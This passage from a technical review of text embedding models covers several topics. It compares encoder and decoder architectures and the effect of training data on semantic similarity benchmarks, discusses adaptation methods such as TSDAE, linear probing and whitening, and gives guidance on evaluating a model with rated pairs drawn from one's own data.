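| BERT | 0.3789 | 0.0207 | 0.3247 |
| FinBERT | 0.4198 | 0.1102 | 0.3978 |
| bge-large (tuned BERT) | 0.3396 | 0.6463 | 0.5895 |
| AnglE-BERT (tuned BERT) | 0.3080 | 0.5730 | 0.6088 |
| e5-mistral | 0.3800 | 0.6749 | 0.6475 |
| Fin-E5 (e5-mistral tuned on finance) | 0.4342 | 0.7105 | 0.6767 |

FinBERT's largest gain is in reranking, where it scores 0.64 against BERT's 0.39. On similarity it leads by only 4 points on the usual scale. Tuning on general text pairs improves search far more than FinBERT's financial training does, because it teaches the encoder to represent whole texts, but it doesn't help with financial similarity. The two tuned BERT models score below plain BERT on that task. Tuning seems to have hurt them, but both are three times BERT's size, and Tang and Yang did not test an untuned model of that size. On computing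 definitions, by contrast, adding STS-B to the tuning data raised every encoder's score.

Simple word counts beat all the neural models on financial similarity. The test consists of two datasets from companies' annual reports, which repeat long passages of legal boilerplate. Tang and Yang suggest that the boilerplate makes the encoders less accurate, while word counts benefit from exact matches between standard terms. Alternatively, the encoders may have learned to ignore the differences in wording that the test measures, because much of their training rewards them for giving two differently worded sentences nearly the same vector. In an annual report, a small change of wording can signal a change in the company's position. Two datasets are too few to confirm either explanation.

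Fin-E5 allows a cleaner comparison, using a larger model. It is e5-mistral, an embedding model with seven billion weights, trained for 100 more steps on synthetic financial questions and documents. A language model generated these by taking a financial text and describing who might use it, such as a pension fund manager, and what that person might ask. The extra training improved most tasks, raising the similarity score from 0.380 to 0.434 and classification from 0.645 to 0.757, but it lowered clustering slightly and summarisation from 0.528 to 0.480.

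### Similarity as the training pairs define it

*Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) puts the general problem this way: the notion of similarity that an embedding model learns is "corpus-driven", so it often fails on definitions of similarity that it did not meet in training. The contrastive loss has no definition of its own. It brings together whatever texts the training data pair up, and the common sources pair texts up for very different reasons:

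| Source | Two texts that count as a match |
|---|---|
| Quora | Two questions that ask the same thing |
| Flickr30k | Two descriptions of the same photo |
| NLI entailment | A sentence and a statement that must be true if the sentence is |
| Excerpts | Two passages from the same document |
| Stack Exchange | A question and its answer |
| Citations | A paper and another paper it cites |

Jian and colleagues quote an NLI triple that matches "Two dogs are running" with "There are animals outdoors". Training treats the pair as a perfect match, but STS-B's raters would presumably give it a middling score, because the second sentence leaves out how many animals there are, what kind they are and what they are doing. Likewise, *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* points out that a model that has learned to put paraphrases together will not necessarily put a question near its long answer, because the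 two are worded so differently.

*Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022) introduced embeddings that beat earlier ones at search and classification but did worse on sentence similarity benchmarks. It suggests that the models may not be optimised for the definition of similarity those benchmarks use. It gives the example of "Jack loves Jill" and "Mary loves chocolates", which have the same structure and verb but are about different people and different kinds of love, so whether they are similar depends on the purpose of the comparison.

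Training data can also teach an encoder a new definition of similarity. *Description-Based Text Similarity* (2023) covers searches in which the user describes the kind of text they want. For example, "a company that renamed itself after a scandal" should find a passage about a particular firm that did so. Ordinary similarity encoders do badly at this because the passage is more specific than the description and shares few words with it. Encoders trained on pairs of texts and descriptions written by a language model outperformed strong general encoders trained on far more data.

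The 2025 study of synthetic data tested how widely such lessons spread. Its researchers generated about 500,000 training examples with Llama 3.1, an open language model, and sorted them by the length of the two texts. A short query with a long document resembles search, and a long text with a short one resembles classification, where the short text is a label. Two short texts or two long ones resemble similarity scoring. The researchers trained an embedding model on all 16 possible combinations of these four kinds, always on top of the same public data. The influence of one kind is then

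influence = mean score of the 8 models trained with it − mean score of the 8 models trained without it

Each kind appears with every combination of the others, so its influence does not depend on one particular mixture.

Adding synthetic data raised one seven-billion-weight model's overall MTEB score from 63.1 to 65.5, but the gains were limited to some tasks. Matching long texts to short ones raised classification by 6.65 points and clustering by 1.19. Matching short texts to long ones raised reranking by 0.27 but lowered sentence similarity by 1.34, possibly because the encoder was learning to place a query near a document that answers it. Pairs of short texts, which look most like STS-B, produced no statistically significant improvement in any category. Within clustering, only two datasets improved significantly, one of Stack Exchange posts and one of arXiv papers.

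These models generate text as well as embed it, and are far larger than BERT, so the size of each effect may not carry over to a BERT encoder. With four kinds of data and seven types of task, one or two of the smaller effects could have passed the significance test by chance. The 6.65-point gain is too large to attribute to chance, and it came from data built to resemble the task that improved.

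## Same training data, different architecture

Training a different architecture on the same sentence pairs can change an STS-B score as much as training on different pairs. The size and sometimes the direction of the change depend on the task the encoder is later used for.

### BERT and ALBERT in two set-ups

Choi and colleagues tuned the base sizes of BERT and ALBERT on the same pairs with the same settings, as bi-encoders and as cross-encoders. They also tried a version of the bi-encoder with a small convolutional network on top. A convolution computes each new vector from a short window of neighbouring token vectors, so this version pools the sentence in a way it has learned, where the plain bi-encoder takes a simple average. These are the STS-B test scores:

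| Set-up | Tuning data | BERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged token vectors | none | 47.29 | 47.84 |
| Bi-encoder | NLI | 77.22 | 74.05 |
| Bi-encoder | STS-B | 84.66 | 74.33 |
| Bi-encoder | NLI, then STS-B | 85.32 | 77.59 |
| Bi-encoder with convolution | NLI | 76.77 | 73.70 |
| Bi-encoder with convolution | STS-B | 85.72 | 82.30 |
| Bi-encoder with convolution | NLI, then STS-B | 85.91 | 83.49 |
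| Cross-encoder | STS-B | 88.58 | 90.13 |

BERT and ALBERT start at the same level. As a bi-encoder tuned on both datasets, ALBERT ends almost 8 points behind BERT, but as a cross-encoder it ends 1.5 points ahead. Someone who chose ALBERT for a search index based on the cross-encoder results would have picked the worse encoder.

Choi and colleagues call the reversal surprising. They report that ALBERT was less stable than BERT, attribute this to its shared weights, and suggest that the convolution helps ALBERT by dampening the instability. They offer this only as "a possible explanation" and did not test it. They give no repeated runs that would show the instability, and their introduction says weight sharing helps stabilise training. Giving ALBERT several separate groups of layers instead of one would test the explanation directly, but they used one group throughout and left varying the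 number of groups for future work.

Their table also contains some evidence against the idea that shared weights make ALBERT unstable. If they did so in general, the instability should also have appeared in the long NLI run. But after NLI training alone, ALBERT is only 3 points behind BERT, and the convolution slightly lowers both scores. Most of the gap opens during the STS-B stage, and the convolution closes most of it there.

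Another possible cause is the learning rate. Choi and colleagues trained the plain bi-encoders at 0.00002, the rate Reimers and Gurevych had used for BERT, and the versions with a convolution at half that rate. Because ALBERT reuses one layer twelve times, a rate that suits BERT may be too high for it. Part of the gain from the convolution could therefore come from the lower learning rate, but nobody has separated the two effects.

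### Encoders against decoders

Many of the best embedding models, including Qwen3 Embedding, start from a decoder, which learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. These decoders are usually much larger than BERT and trained on far more text, so their leaderboard scores don't show whether the decoder architecture is better for embeddings.

In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) compared the two architectures by building matched pairs of models. Each pair has an encoder modelled on ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, and a decoder modelled on Meta's Llama. Both models have the same tokeniser, the same vector width and about the same number of weights, either 0.5 or 1 billion. They were trained on the same 10 billion tokens (20 billion for the larger size), then went through the same two rounds of contrastive training,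 the first on about 44 million text pairs. From contrastive training onward, the decoders could attend to words on both sides, as an encoder does.

A third model had the same configuration as the decoder, but its developers had already pre-trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many. The English results are averages over five kinds of task, with the average for nine similarity datasets beside them:

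| Model | 0.5B, all tasks | 0.5B, similarity | 1B, all tasks | 1B, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, from scratch | 53.66 | 76.04 | 54.77 | 76.72 |
| Decoder, from scratch | 52.12 | 74.10 | 52.93 | 75.45 |
| Decoder, 10 trillion tokens | 56.54 | 78.91 | 57.56 | 79.78 |

With equal pre-training, the encoder scores higher than the decoder, and this holds at both sizes in Japanese. A decoder pre-trained on a thousand times more text outscores both, except on Japanese search at 0.5 billion weights, where it scored 55.47 and the encoder scored 61.11.

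Okada and colleagues also tried two other decoder designs, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Trained from scratch, these scored 1.0 and 1.9 points below the encoder, with the Llama design in between, so the choice of decoder design changed the score by about a point. Starting from pre-trained models of the same two designs added 5 points or more. The amount of text explains only part of that gain, since a model pre-trained on 100 billion tokens improved about as much as one pre-trained on 18 trillion. Okada and colleagues suspect that the quality and mix of the text also matter.

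The two models differ in layer design as well as training task. Most of the encoder's layers attend to a window of 128 tokens, while the decoder's layers attend to the full context and save resources in another way. The encoder's lead therefore reflects both differences combined, as Okada and colleagues acknowledge.

The size of the lead also depends on how the models are used, as it did with ALBERT. Okada and colleagues tuned each model directly on STS-B, before any embedding training, to read both sentences together and score their similarity. The English 0.5B encoder reached 82.53 and the matching decoder 67.24, a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 points between their embeddings. The decoders kept their left-to-right attention in this test, so they processed the first sentence without any information from the second. The gaps between decoder designs also widened, with the Mistral design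 at 75.16 and the Qwen2.5 design at 64.84.

### Alignment and uniformity across the pairs

Alignment and uniformity did not correctly rank the three models in each group, which suggests that they don't capture the quality of an encoder. At 0.5 billion weights, the from-scratch decoder had the best alignment but the worst average task score. The heavily pre-trained decoder had the best average score in every group but did not consistently lead on alignment or uniformity.

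Contrastive training also made uniformity worse in every model that started from scratch. For the Japanese 0.5B encoder, it worsened from −1.80 to −0.99. In SimCSE, the same kind of loss spread BERT's vectors out, perhaps because they were so crowded to begin with.

The twelve main models also lack the outlier positions that Rudman and colleagues found in older networks. The most variable position in the vector accounts for less than 0.5% of the total variance, and deleting the eight most variable positions changed similarity scores by at most 0.2 points.

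### Two more matched families

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained a cleaner set of pairs in *Seq vs Seq*, called Ettin, with sizes from 17 million to 1 billion weights. The two models in a pair have the same layers, data and training schedule, and differ only in the direction of attention and the prediction task. Most sizes were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so these models are far better trained than Okada and colleagues' from-scratch pairs.

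The encoders beat the decoders on both encoder tasks that Weller and colleagues compared them on. At 150 million weights, the encoder labelled 89.2% of MNLI pairs correctly and the decoder 85.6%. On web search, the encoder's nDCG was 39.97 and the decoder's 37.71. An encoder with 400 million weights beat the decoder with 1 billion on both tasks, although the largest models were trained on only a third as much text as the others.

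Weller and colleagues then trained each decoder on another 50 billion tokens to predict masked tokens, with attention in both directions. This recovered most of the loss on search (39.49 at 150 million weights) and almost none of it on MNLI (85.8%).

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, reached a different conclusion about such conversions. They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion weights and repeated all fine-tuning with five random seeds. Masked-word training generally gave better results here too, most clearly on question answering and sentence classification. But when they gave an encoder and a decoder the same amount of extra masked-word training, the converted decoder did better.

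Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of training text. A decoder learns from every token it reads and an encoder only from the masked ones, so the decoder improves faster at first. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, which may be too few for the encoder to build up its full lead. Their own learning curves fit this explanation, with the decoder leading on classification for about the first 24 billion tokens and on search for about the first 47 billion.

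Okada and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern. They trained their models on only 10 or 20 billion tokens, an amount at which a decoder should have been ahead, but the English 0.5B encoder led at every checkpoint, starting a quarter of the way through the first stage of pre-training. The two studies differ in layer design and in the contrastive training that Okada and colleagues added, and it's unclear which of these matters.

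### ModernBERT, DeBERTaV3 and the text they read

Several research groups have tried to improve on BERT while keeping the encoder. DeBERTaV3 keeps a token's content and position separate when it computes attention, and it is trained to detect which tokens a smaller network has replaced. ModernBERT is designed mainly for speed and long texts. Its developers reported better results than DeBERTaV3's but did not disclose their training data, so the gain could have come from the data rather than the architecture.

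Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, settled this for French. They trained a ModernBERT on exactly the corpus behind existing French models of the DeBERTaV3 and RoBERTa types. They trained a second ModernBERT on another corpus, which they had filtered for quality and which held about three times as much distinct text. Each score is an average over five seeds:

| Model | Pre-training text | Inference accuracy | Paraphrase accuracy | Question answering (F1) |
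|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa type | shared | 81.75 | 92.00 | 80.39 |
| ModernBERT | shared | 83.28 | 92.79 | 81.34 |
| DeBERTaV3 type | shared | 84.82 | 93.06 | 83.04 |
| ModernBERT | filtered | 83.66 | 92.55 | 81.11 |

When trained on the same text, the DeBERTaV3 architecture scored higher than ModernBERT on every task, although it made only one pass through the corpus and ModernBERT made more than three. ModernBERT's pre-training took about 1,300 GPU-hours, against 2,700 for DeBERTaV3. The filtered text made ModernBERT learn faster but hardly changed its final scores. The differences between the ModernBERT models trained on the two texts are about as large as the variation between seeds.

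The paraphrase test is the French part of PAWS-X, a translated version of PAWS. All four models had trained on pairs like these, and their scores are within about a point of each other. Zhang and colleagues' BERT gained 52 points from extra word-swapped training pairs, so the choice among these designs matters little by comparison, at least for the word-overlap shortcut.

Antoun and colleagues also saw instability similar to what Choi and colleagues suspected in ALBERT. Some ModernBERT runs on French question answering failed to converge, which never happened with the older designs, and the final models were particularly sensitive to the learning rate.

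For English, Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *NeoBERT*, modernised a BERT-like network in steps. After each change they pre-trained a new model in full and tested it on GLUE, the suite of language tasks that includes STS-B. The changes that helped most were replacing Wikipedia and books with a much larger web corpus, which raised the average score by 3.6%, and enlarging the network. Newer position encodings, new activation functions and a different normalisation, all introduced together, helped less. The changes were cumulative, though, so each gain depends on the earlier ones.

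A more useful check for anyone worried about transfer is buried in Weller and colleagues' appendix. They tuned BERT, ModernBERT and Ettin as cross-encoders, first on MNLI and then on STS-B. Separately, they tuned the same networks as bi-encoders for web search and scored them on the similarity tasks in MTEB, for which they had no similarity training:

| Encoder | Tuned on STS-B | Tuned on search, tested on similarity |
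|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 89.4 | 74.8 |
| ModernBERT-base | 91.8 | 75.3 |
| Ettin, 150 million weights | 92.2 | 74.9 |
| BERT-large | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| Ettin, 17 million weights | 87.2 | 71.6 |
| Ettin, 1 billion weights | 93.2 | 77.7 |

The two newer base-size encoders beat BERT-base by 2.4 and 2.8 points when they train on the benchmark's own data, but by half a point or less when the training data come from somewhere else. Increasing model size from 17 million to 1 billion weights, however, adds about 6 points in both columns. The left column somewhat overstates every model's score because Weller and colleagues tried 160 combinations of settings per model and reported the best. The columns also differ in set-up, so the lead may have shrunk partly because of the switch to bi-encoders.

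### Six encoders, one recipe

The smallest architecture effect comes from *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026). Hoche et al. wanted to detect wrong answers from a language model by asking it the same question 20 times and treating disagreement among the answers as a warning. This requires an encoder that can tell whether two answers agree.

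Ordinary sentence encoders are poor at distinguishing sentences that differ only in a key fact. Hoche and colleagues compared correct answers with copies in which only that fact had changed, such as replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*. An off-the-shelf encoder gave such pairs an average cosine of 0.91. They retrained it on answers to 1,720 questions, using two correct answers and one wrong answer to the same question in each training example. The loss pushed the cosine between the two correct answers at least 0.2 above the cosine between a correct answer and the wrong one. After training, the average cosine for the altered pairs was 0.45.

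Six encoders received the same training, including two based on MPNet, one on RoBERTa-large and two on the larger T5 network. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a right one, where 0.5 is guessing. All six finished between 0.750 and 0.759. Their ranking changed during training, and the larger networks were not consistently better. Even the weakest of the six beat the best untrained encoder.

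Then they kept one encoder and changed the wrong answers it trained on:

| Training examples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct pairs only, no wrong answers | 0.650 |
| No training | 0.679 |
| Wrong answers taken from other questions | 0.705 |
| Wrong answers to the same question | 0.759 |

Taking the wrong answers from the same question raised the score by 0.054, six times the spread across the six encoders. The score ranged from 0.749 to 0.765 when the loss's margin and the learning rate were changed, so these settings also mattered more than the choice of encoder.

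All six encoders had been trained to produce sentence embeddings before Hoche and colleagues used them. That training may have evened out differences between the original pre-trained networks, so a test that started from plain BERT and plain ALBERT might well have found a bigger gap.

### Why the two effects resist a common scale

Four of these studies vary both the network and the data, which allows a rough comparison within each. The AUROC figures are multiplied by 100 here:

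| Experiment | Measure | Effect of the network | Effect of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT or ALBERT as a bi-encoder | STS-B | 7.7 | 8.1 (BERT, adding STS-B to NLI) |
| Encoder or decoder, English 0.5B | Similarity average | 1.9 | 4.8 (decoder, far more pre-training text) |
| Three French designs | Inference accuracy | 3.1 | 0.4 (filtered pre-training text) |
| Six sentence encoders | AUROC | 0.9 | 5.4 (harder wrong answers) |

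Training data had a larger effect than architecture in two rows, about the same effect in one, and a smaller effect in the French study. This count is only weak evidence of which matters more, because the two effects aren't independent.

ALBERT tuned on NLI pairs scored 74.05, and BERT tuned on NLI pairs and STS-B scored 85.32, a difference of 11.27 points. The share of that difference due to architecture depends on which change is made first. If the switch to BERT comes first, it adds 3.17 points, and tuning on STS-B then adds 8.10. In the opposite order, tuning on STS-B adds 3.54 points and the switch to BERT adds 7.73. The switch therefore accounts for 28% of the difference in the first order and 69% in the second. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because BERT gains more than twice as much from STS-B as ALBERT does.

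The sizes of these effects also depend on what the researchers chose to test. Hoche and colleagues' data effect doubles to 10.9 if the comparison includes the run with no wrong answers. Much of the range in SimCSE's comparison of sentence pairs comes from its worst choice, treating contradictions as matches. Nobody tests deliberately bad architectures in the same way. Most of the networks in these studies had already performed well, which keeps the range of their scores narrow.

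A point also doesn't mean the same thing in every row. A language model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times looks certain however good the encoder is, so even a perfect encoder would score below an AUROC of 100. This limit narrows the differences between the six encoders. Antoun and colleagues similarly suspect that the French benchmarks are too close to saturation to show the benefit of better text. Dividing each effect by the variation between repeated runs would give a fairer unit, but Choi and colleagues report only one score per model, as do Hoche and colleagues for their six encoders.

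Comparing downloaded models also changes more than the architecture. Each model comes with its own pre-training text and task, and BERT, ALBERT and DeBERTaV3 all had different tasks. Ettin's pairs and those of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues avoid most of this problem, but neither study scored its encoders and decoders on semantic similarity. None of the matched studies fine-tuned several architectures on STS-B and then tested them, alongside the untuned models, on rated pairs from a new source. Without that experiment, we don't know how much of a lead on STS-B would carry over to other text.

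## Methods for keeping performance on new data

Someone who needs an encoder to work on unfamiliar text can train it on that text, fine-tune it in a way that changes it less, correct its vectors afterwards, or start from a model already trained on many kinds of text pairs.

### Training on unlabelled text

Domain adaptation is extra training on text from the field in which the model will work. Such text rarely comes with similarity ratings, so the training task has to supply its own answers. In TSDAE, the method of Wang, Reimers and Gurevych, the task is to repair damaged sentences:

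1. The training program deletes a random 60% of a sentence's words. "The update broke the sound driver on my laptop" might become "update sound driver laptop".
2. The encoder reads the remaining words and outputs one vector, the final vector of the classification token.
3. A second network, the decoder, writes out the original sentence one word at a time. It receives the words so far and the encoder's single vector, but not the vectors of the other tokens.
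4. The loss is the sum of −log *p* over the sentence, where *p* is the probability the decoder gave to each correct word. The encoder and decoder share their weights, so each update changes both.
5. After training, the user discards the decoder and keeps the encoder.

In an ordinary encoder–decoder network, the decoder can use the vector of every input token, so no single vector has to represent the sentence. TSDAE gives the decoder only one vector for the whole sentence, so the loss can fall far only if that vector captures what the sentence is about. Wang, Reimers and Gurevych chose the 60% deletion rate and the other settings by their scores on STS-B, which they call a poor guide to practical tasks, so different settings might suit other text better.

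### Why the target text should come first

An encoder that has trained on unlabelled target text can still benefit from NLI pairs and STS-B. Wang, Reimers and Gurevych tried both orders with four label-free methods. These are averages over their four practical tasks (two on forum questions, one on tweets, one on related papers):

| Method | Target text only | NLI and STS-B, then target text | Target text, then NLI and STS-B |
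|---|---|---|---|
| TSDAE | 55.2 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Masked-word training | 52.9 | 51.1 | 55.9 |
| Contrastive Tension | 52.4 | 52.9 | 53.0 |
| SimCSE | 50.6 | 51.2 | 52.4 |

The encoder trained on NLI pairs and STS-B scores 52.3 with no adaptation. Adding masked-word training after those stages, which is the wrong order, lowers the score to 51.1. Scores fall on duplicate forum questions (12.9 to 9.7) and tweets (72.2 to 69) but rise on related papers. The overall drop is probably because masked-word training does not train whole-sentence vectors, so it gradually undoes what the encoder learned from NLI and STS-B. TSDAE does train a sentence vector, and it still helps when applied after those stages, though less than when applied before them.

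When its training steps are done in the right order, TSDAE scores 4.2 points higher on average than the unadapted encoder. Half of that gain comes from finding related papers, where the score rose by 8.2 points. The score for finding duplicate forum questions rose by only 1.5 points.

About 10,000 sentences are usually enough for TSDAE. Wang, Reimers and Gurevych varied the amount from 128 to 65,536, and most scores stopped rising around there, except on the duplicate-question task, whose text comes from 12 very different forums. The figure also assumes that the encoder already handles the language well. For Latin, *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* reports that TSDAE needed about 184,000 sentences, whereas label-free contrastive training did best with 4,000 to 8,000. Contrastive training was better at retrieval there, and TSDAE was better at detecting whether a match existed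 at all.

The starting network also matters. TSDAE scored 47.6 starting from BART and 31.7 from T5, both worse than the 50.5 it reached from random weights. BART and T5 had already learned to rebuild damaged text in pre-training, so they could reduce the loss without producing better sentence vectors.

### What labels and repeated training cost

Training on labelled pairs from the target task raises the average to 61.6, a gain more than twice TSDAE's. However, it requires many labelled pairs, from 13,000 for the duplicate-question forums to 380,000 for scientific papers.

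Training on annotated pairs may help less with parts of a field that the pairs don't cover. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) describes earlier work by Biesner and colleagues on finding the international accounting rules that apply to a company's disclosures. With label-free adaptation alone, fewer than 20% of the right rules appeared in the top five results. Training on annotated pairs raised that share above 90% for rules with examples in the training data, and above 30% for rules with none.

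Putting the target text first also means repeating the NLI stage for every new field. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaSent*, avoided this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They froze a general encoder, trained only the adapter on general sentence pairs, and then inserted it into copies of the same encoder that had each been given masked-word training on a different field. On 17 classification datasets with eight labelled examples per class, this matched or beat repeating the NLI stage. They did not test graded similarity.

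### Training the output layer first

Head-only training, also called linear probing, leaves the encoder frozen. Kumar and colleagues recommend doing this before fine-tuning the whole network, so that fine-tuning starts from an output layer close to its correct value. In the earlier two-number example, training the head alone fits the training input exactly, so fine-tuning has no error left to correct and changes nothing.

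The training program runs the encoder once over the training data and stores the vectors. It fits the output layer to these vectors, usually by logistic regression, and then tunes all the weights, often at a lower learning rate. Fitting the output layer takes little compute because it reuses the stored vectors.

Two groups have tested the method on text with RoBERTa-base. Tomihari and Sato trained on 3,000 Amazon reviews and tested on three other sentiment datasets. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, trained on 1,000 examples from each of five sentiment datasets and tested each model on the other four, which gives 20 tests. The table shows average accuracy:

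| Test data | Output layer only | Full fine-tuning | Output layer first, then full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images like the training ones | 82.9 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| Ten new image sets | 66.2 | 59.3 | 68.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 83.0 | 88.7 | 88.9 |
| Three new sentiment sets | 49.8 | 56.4 | 57.1 |
| Twenty sentiment tests | – | 86.7 | 87.4 |

The gain on new data is almost 10 points for images and 0.7 for text in both studies. Raman and colleagues' gain is at least consistent, with an improvement in 17 of the 20 tests. Tomihari and Sato's gain is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

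The method did prevent most of the distortion in RoBERTa, whose features moved only a seventh to a tenth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning, on both familiar and unfamiliar reviews. If distortion had caused most of the drop on new reviews, preventing most of it should have recovered more than 0.7 points. RoBERTa's frozen features are also much weaker for these tasks than the image features were, since training only the output layer does worse than full fine-tuning even on new text.

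The method can also make a classifier overconfident. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the average gap between the model's predicted probability and its accuracy was 18.9 points, compared with 13.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a single fitted constant reduced both gaps to about 2 points.

Two alternatives did at least as well on new text. LoRA freezes the pre-trained weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose products are added to some of those weights. In Tomihari and Sato's tests, it scored 58.3 on the three new sets but lost 2.6 points on Amazon reviews. Raman and colleagues appended words such as "This movie is" and the mask symbol to each review, then trained RoBERTa to replace the mask with a word that stood for the label, so the model needed no new output layer. This scored 89.2 on the 20 tests, 2.5 points above ordinary fine-tuning, but took about twice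 as much computation.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that training the output layer first only delays feature distortion. In its experiments on small networks, the second stage distorted the features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning and hurt test performance. It proposes a lower learning rate for the inner layers throughout training.

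None of these studies used similarity ratings. A cross-encoder tuned on STS-B could follow the procedure, but the first stage would train its output layer on features that Fukuhata and Kano found nearly useless for the task. A bi-encoder scored by cosine has no output layer to train first, but it can use lower learning rates or frozen layers near the input. González-Márquez and colleagues lost little performance by tuning only the top two of MPNet's 12 layers.

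### Correcting the vectors afterwards

Whitening subtracts the mean from the encoder's output vectors, rotates them onto their principal components, and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that the variance is equal in every direction. It needs only a sample of vectors and doesn't change the encoder's weights, so it takes very little computation.

Suppose two sentences have the centred vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1), and the standard deviations along the two axes are 4 and 1. Their cosine is 15/17, or 0.88. Whitening turns the vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. This improves the score if the first axis reflects word frequency, as the strongest directions in untuned BERT largely do, because the sentences were similar only in a way irrelevant to meaning. It worsens the score if tuning has made the first axis represent meaning.

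Published results mostly fit this account. In *WhiteningBERT* (2021), whitening raised untuned BERT-base's average score on seven similarity tests from 62.97 to 67.77 but lowered its SICK score by 3 points. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024), Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu found that whitening improved the similarity scores of untuned BERT and LLaMA but not those of SimCSE, AnglE or OpenAI's embeddings, and concluded that it does not work for tuned models.

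Whitening also reduced accuracy on classification tasks. Forooghi and colleagues tested it with eight models on seven datasets, and accuracy fell in 55 of the 56 cases. BERT's average dropped from 79.5% to 76.3% and LLaMA's from 81.5% to 66.2%. LLaMA's vectors have 4,096 numbers, but one of the datasets has only 3,777 sentences, so some directions have no measurable spread in that sample. Whitening divides by this spread, and dividing by a value near zero amplifies noise, which may explain why LLaMA's accuracy on that dataset fell from 90% to 61%. Wang, Kuo and Li saw the same pattern when they applied a similar correction to word vectors.

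BERT-flow, another correction of this kind, raised untuned BERT's average on the four practical tasks from 46.3 to 49.2. For the encoder trained on NLI pairs and STS-B, the average rose only from 52.3 to 52.5. That small change includes a gain of 3.7 points on the AskUbuntu forum and a loss of 3.6 on related papers, so anyone who applies such a correction to a tuned model has to test it on their own task.

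### Broad training mixtures

General embedding models train on pairs from many sources, and many now add pairs written by a language model. In the common recipe that *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* reproduces, the language model first generates task descriptions. For each task, it then writes an instruction, a query, a matching text and a hard negative that only looks relevant. The added examples raised the MTEB score of a 1.5-billion-weight model by 5.1 points, about twice the gain of the 7-billion-weight model. Because only some tasks improved, the higher average is weak evidence about whether a particular new field will benefit.

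A larger mixture isn't necessarily a better one. Huang and colleagues compared encoders of the same design as starting points for classification with few labels:

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NLI only | 0.3 million | 68.8 |
| NLI, compressed sentences, duplicate questions | 0.6 million | 70.0 |
| Paraphrases from many sources | 86 million | 70.0 |
| Nearly all available sources | 1 billion | 68.6 |

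The comparison flatters the 0.6 million pairs somewhat, because Huang and colleagues picked those three sources for how well they transferred to classification.

In experiments by Wang, Reimers and Gurevych, training on a broad mixture of datasets gave a modest advantage on unfamiliar text. USE-large, trained on several labelled datasets, beat the encoder trained on NLI pairs and STS-B by about one point each on tweets and related papers, the two tasks whose text USE-large had not been trained on. The two encoders also differ in architecture, so the mixture may not explain the whole difference.

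Embedding models do poorly on BRIGHT, so El Assadi and colleagues used a language model to reorder the embedding model's shortlist, which raised the score from 22.3 to 35.1. On BEIR, the best combination with a reranker scored 60.3, below the 63.1 of the embedding model alone. Reordering the top 100 results cost $10 to $30 per benchmark.

### Checking a model on one's own data

A few hundred rated pairs from the collection in question are a better guide than a leaderboard.

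The first step is to choose the pairs to rate. Two texts drawn at random are almost always unrelated, so most of the ratings would be near zero. It is better to take a few hundred texts and pair each with one other, drawing some partners from the top of a keyword search, some from the top of an embedding model's ranking, and some from further down or at random. A test built only from one model's top results could favour or penalise that model.

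At least two people should rate every pair without seeing any model's score, using a written definition of "similar" that fits the task. If individual raters' scores correlate at 0.6 with each other, even a perfect model would correlate at only about 0.87 with the average of two raters and about 0.94 with the average of five.

The tester should score the same pairs with the tuned encoder, the same encoder before tuning, a general embedding model and simple word counts. Comparing the tuned and untuned scores helps show whether tuning made the encoder worse on the new data or the new data is just harder. Word counts are included because they beat every neural model on FinMTEB's financial similarity test.

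The number of pairs determines how much the result can show. The table uses Fisher's transformation from earlier, with a standard correction that widens the interval for Spearman correlation:

| Rated pairs | 95% interval if the score is 70 | 95% interval if the score is 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50–83 | 73–92 |
| 100 | 57–80 | 77–90 |
| 200 | 61–77 | 80–89 |
| 400 | 64–75 | 81–88 |
| 1,000 | 66–73 | 83–87 |

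If a model scores 85 on STS-B and 70 on 200 labeled pairs from the new text, the sample is large enough to show that the model does worse on the new text. With 400 pairs, the confidence interval narrows to about 6 points either way, and halving it would take about four times as many pairs.

Comparing two models requires a different calculation because both have scored the same pairs. El Assadi and colleagues use a paired bootstrap, which works for any measure, including search measures. It draws a new sample of the same size from the test items, with repeats allowed, and records the difference between the two models' scores on that sample. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. For their best language model and best embedding model, the interval ran from −2.4 to 3.1 points, so they called the two a tie.

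Detecting a small gap between two models' scores takes many sentence pairs. If the true scores are 70 and 65 and the models' outputs correlate at 0.85, a test would need nearly 600 pairs to detect the difference four times out of five. For a gap of 10 points, about 150 pairs would be enough.

If the application depends on particular distinctions, such as who paid whom or which drug a note mentions, the tester should write a set of pairs that differ only in those details and report its score separately. It is worth tuning with several random seeds, since runs that tie on ordinary pairs can differ widely on these. The chosen model will score slightly too high on any pairs used to select it or to decide when to stop training. With 600 rated pairs, a reasonable split is 200 for making those choices and 400 for one final test.
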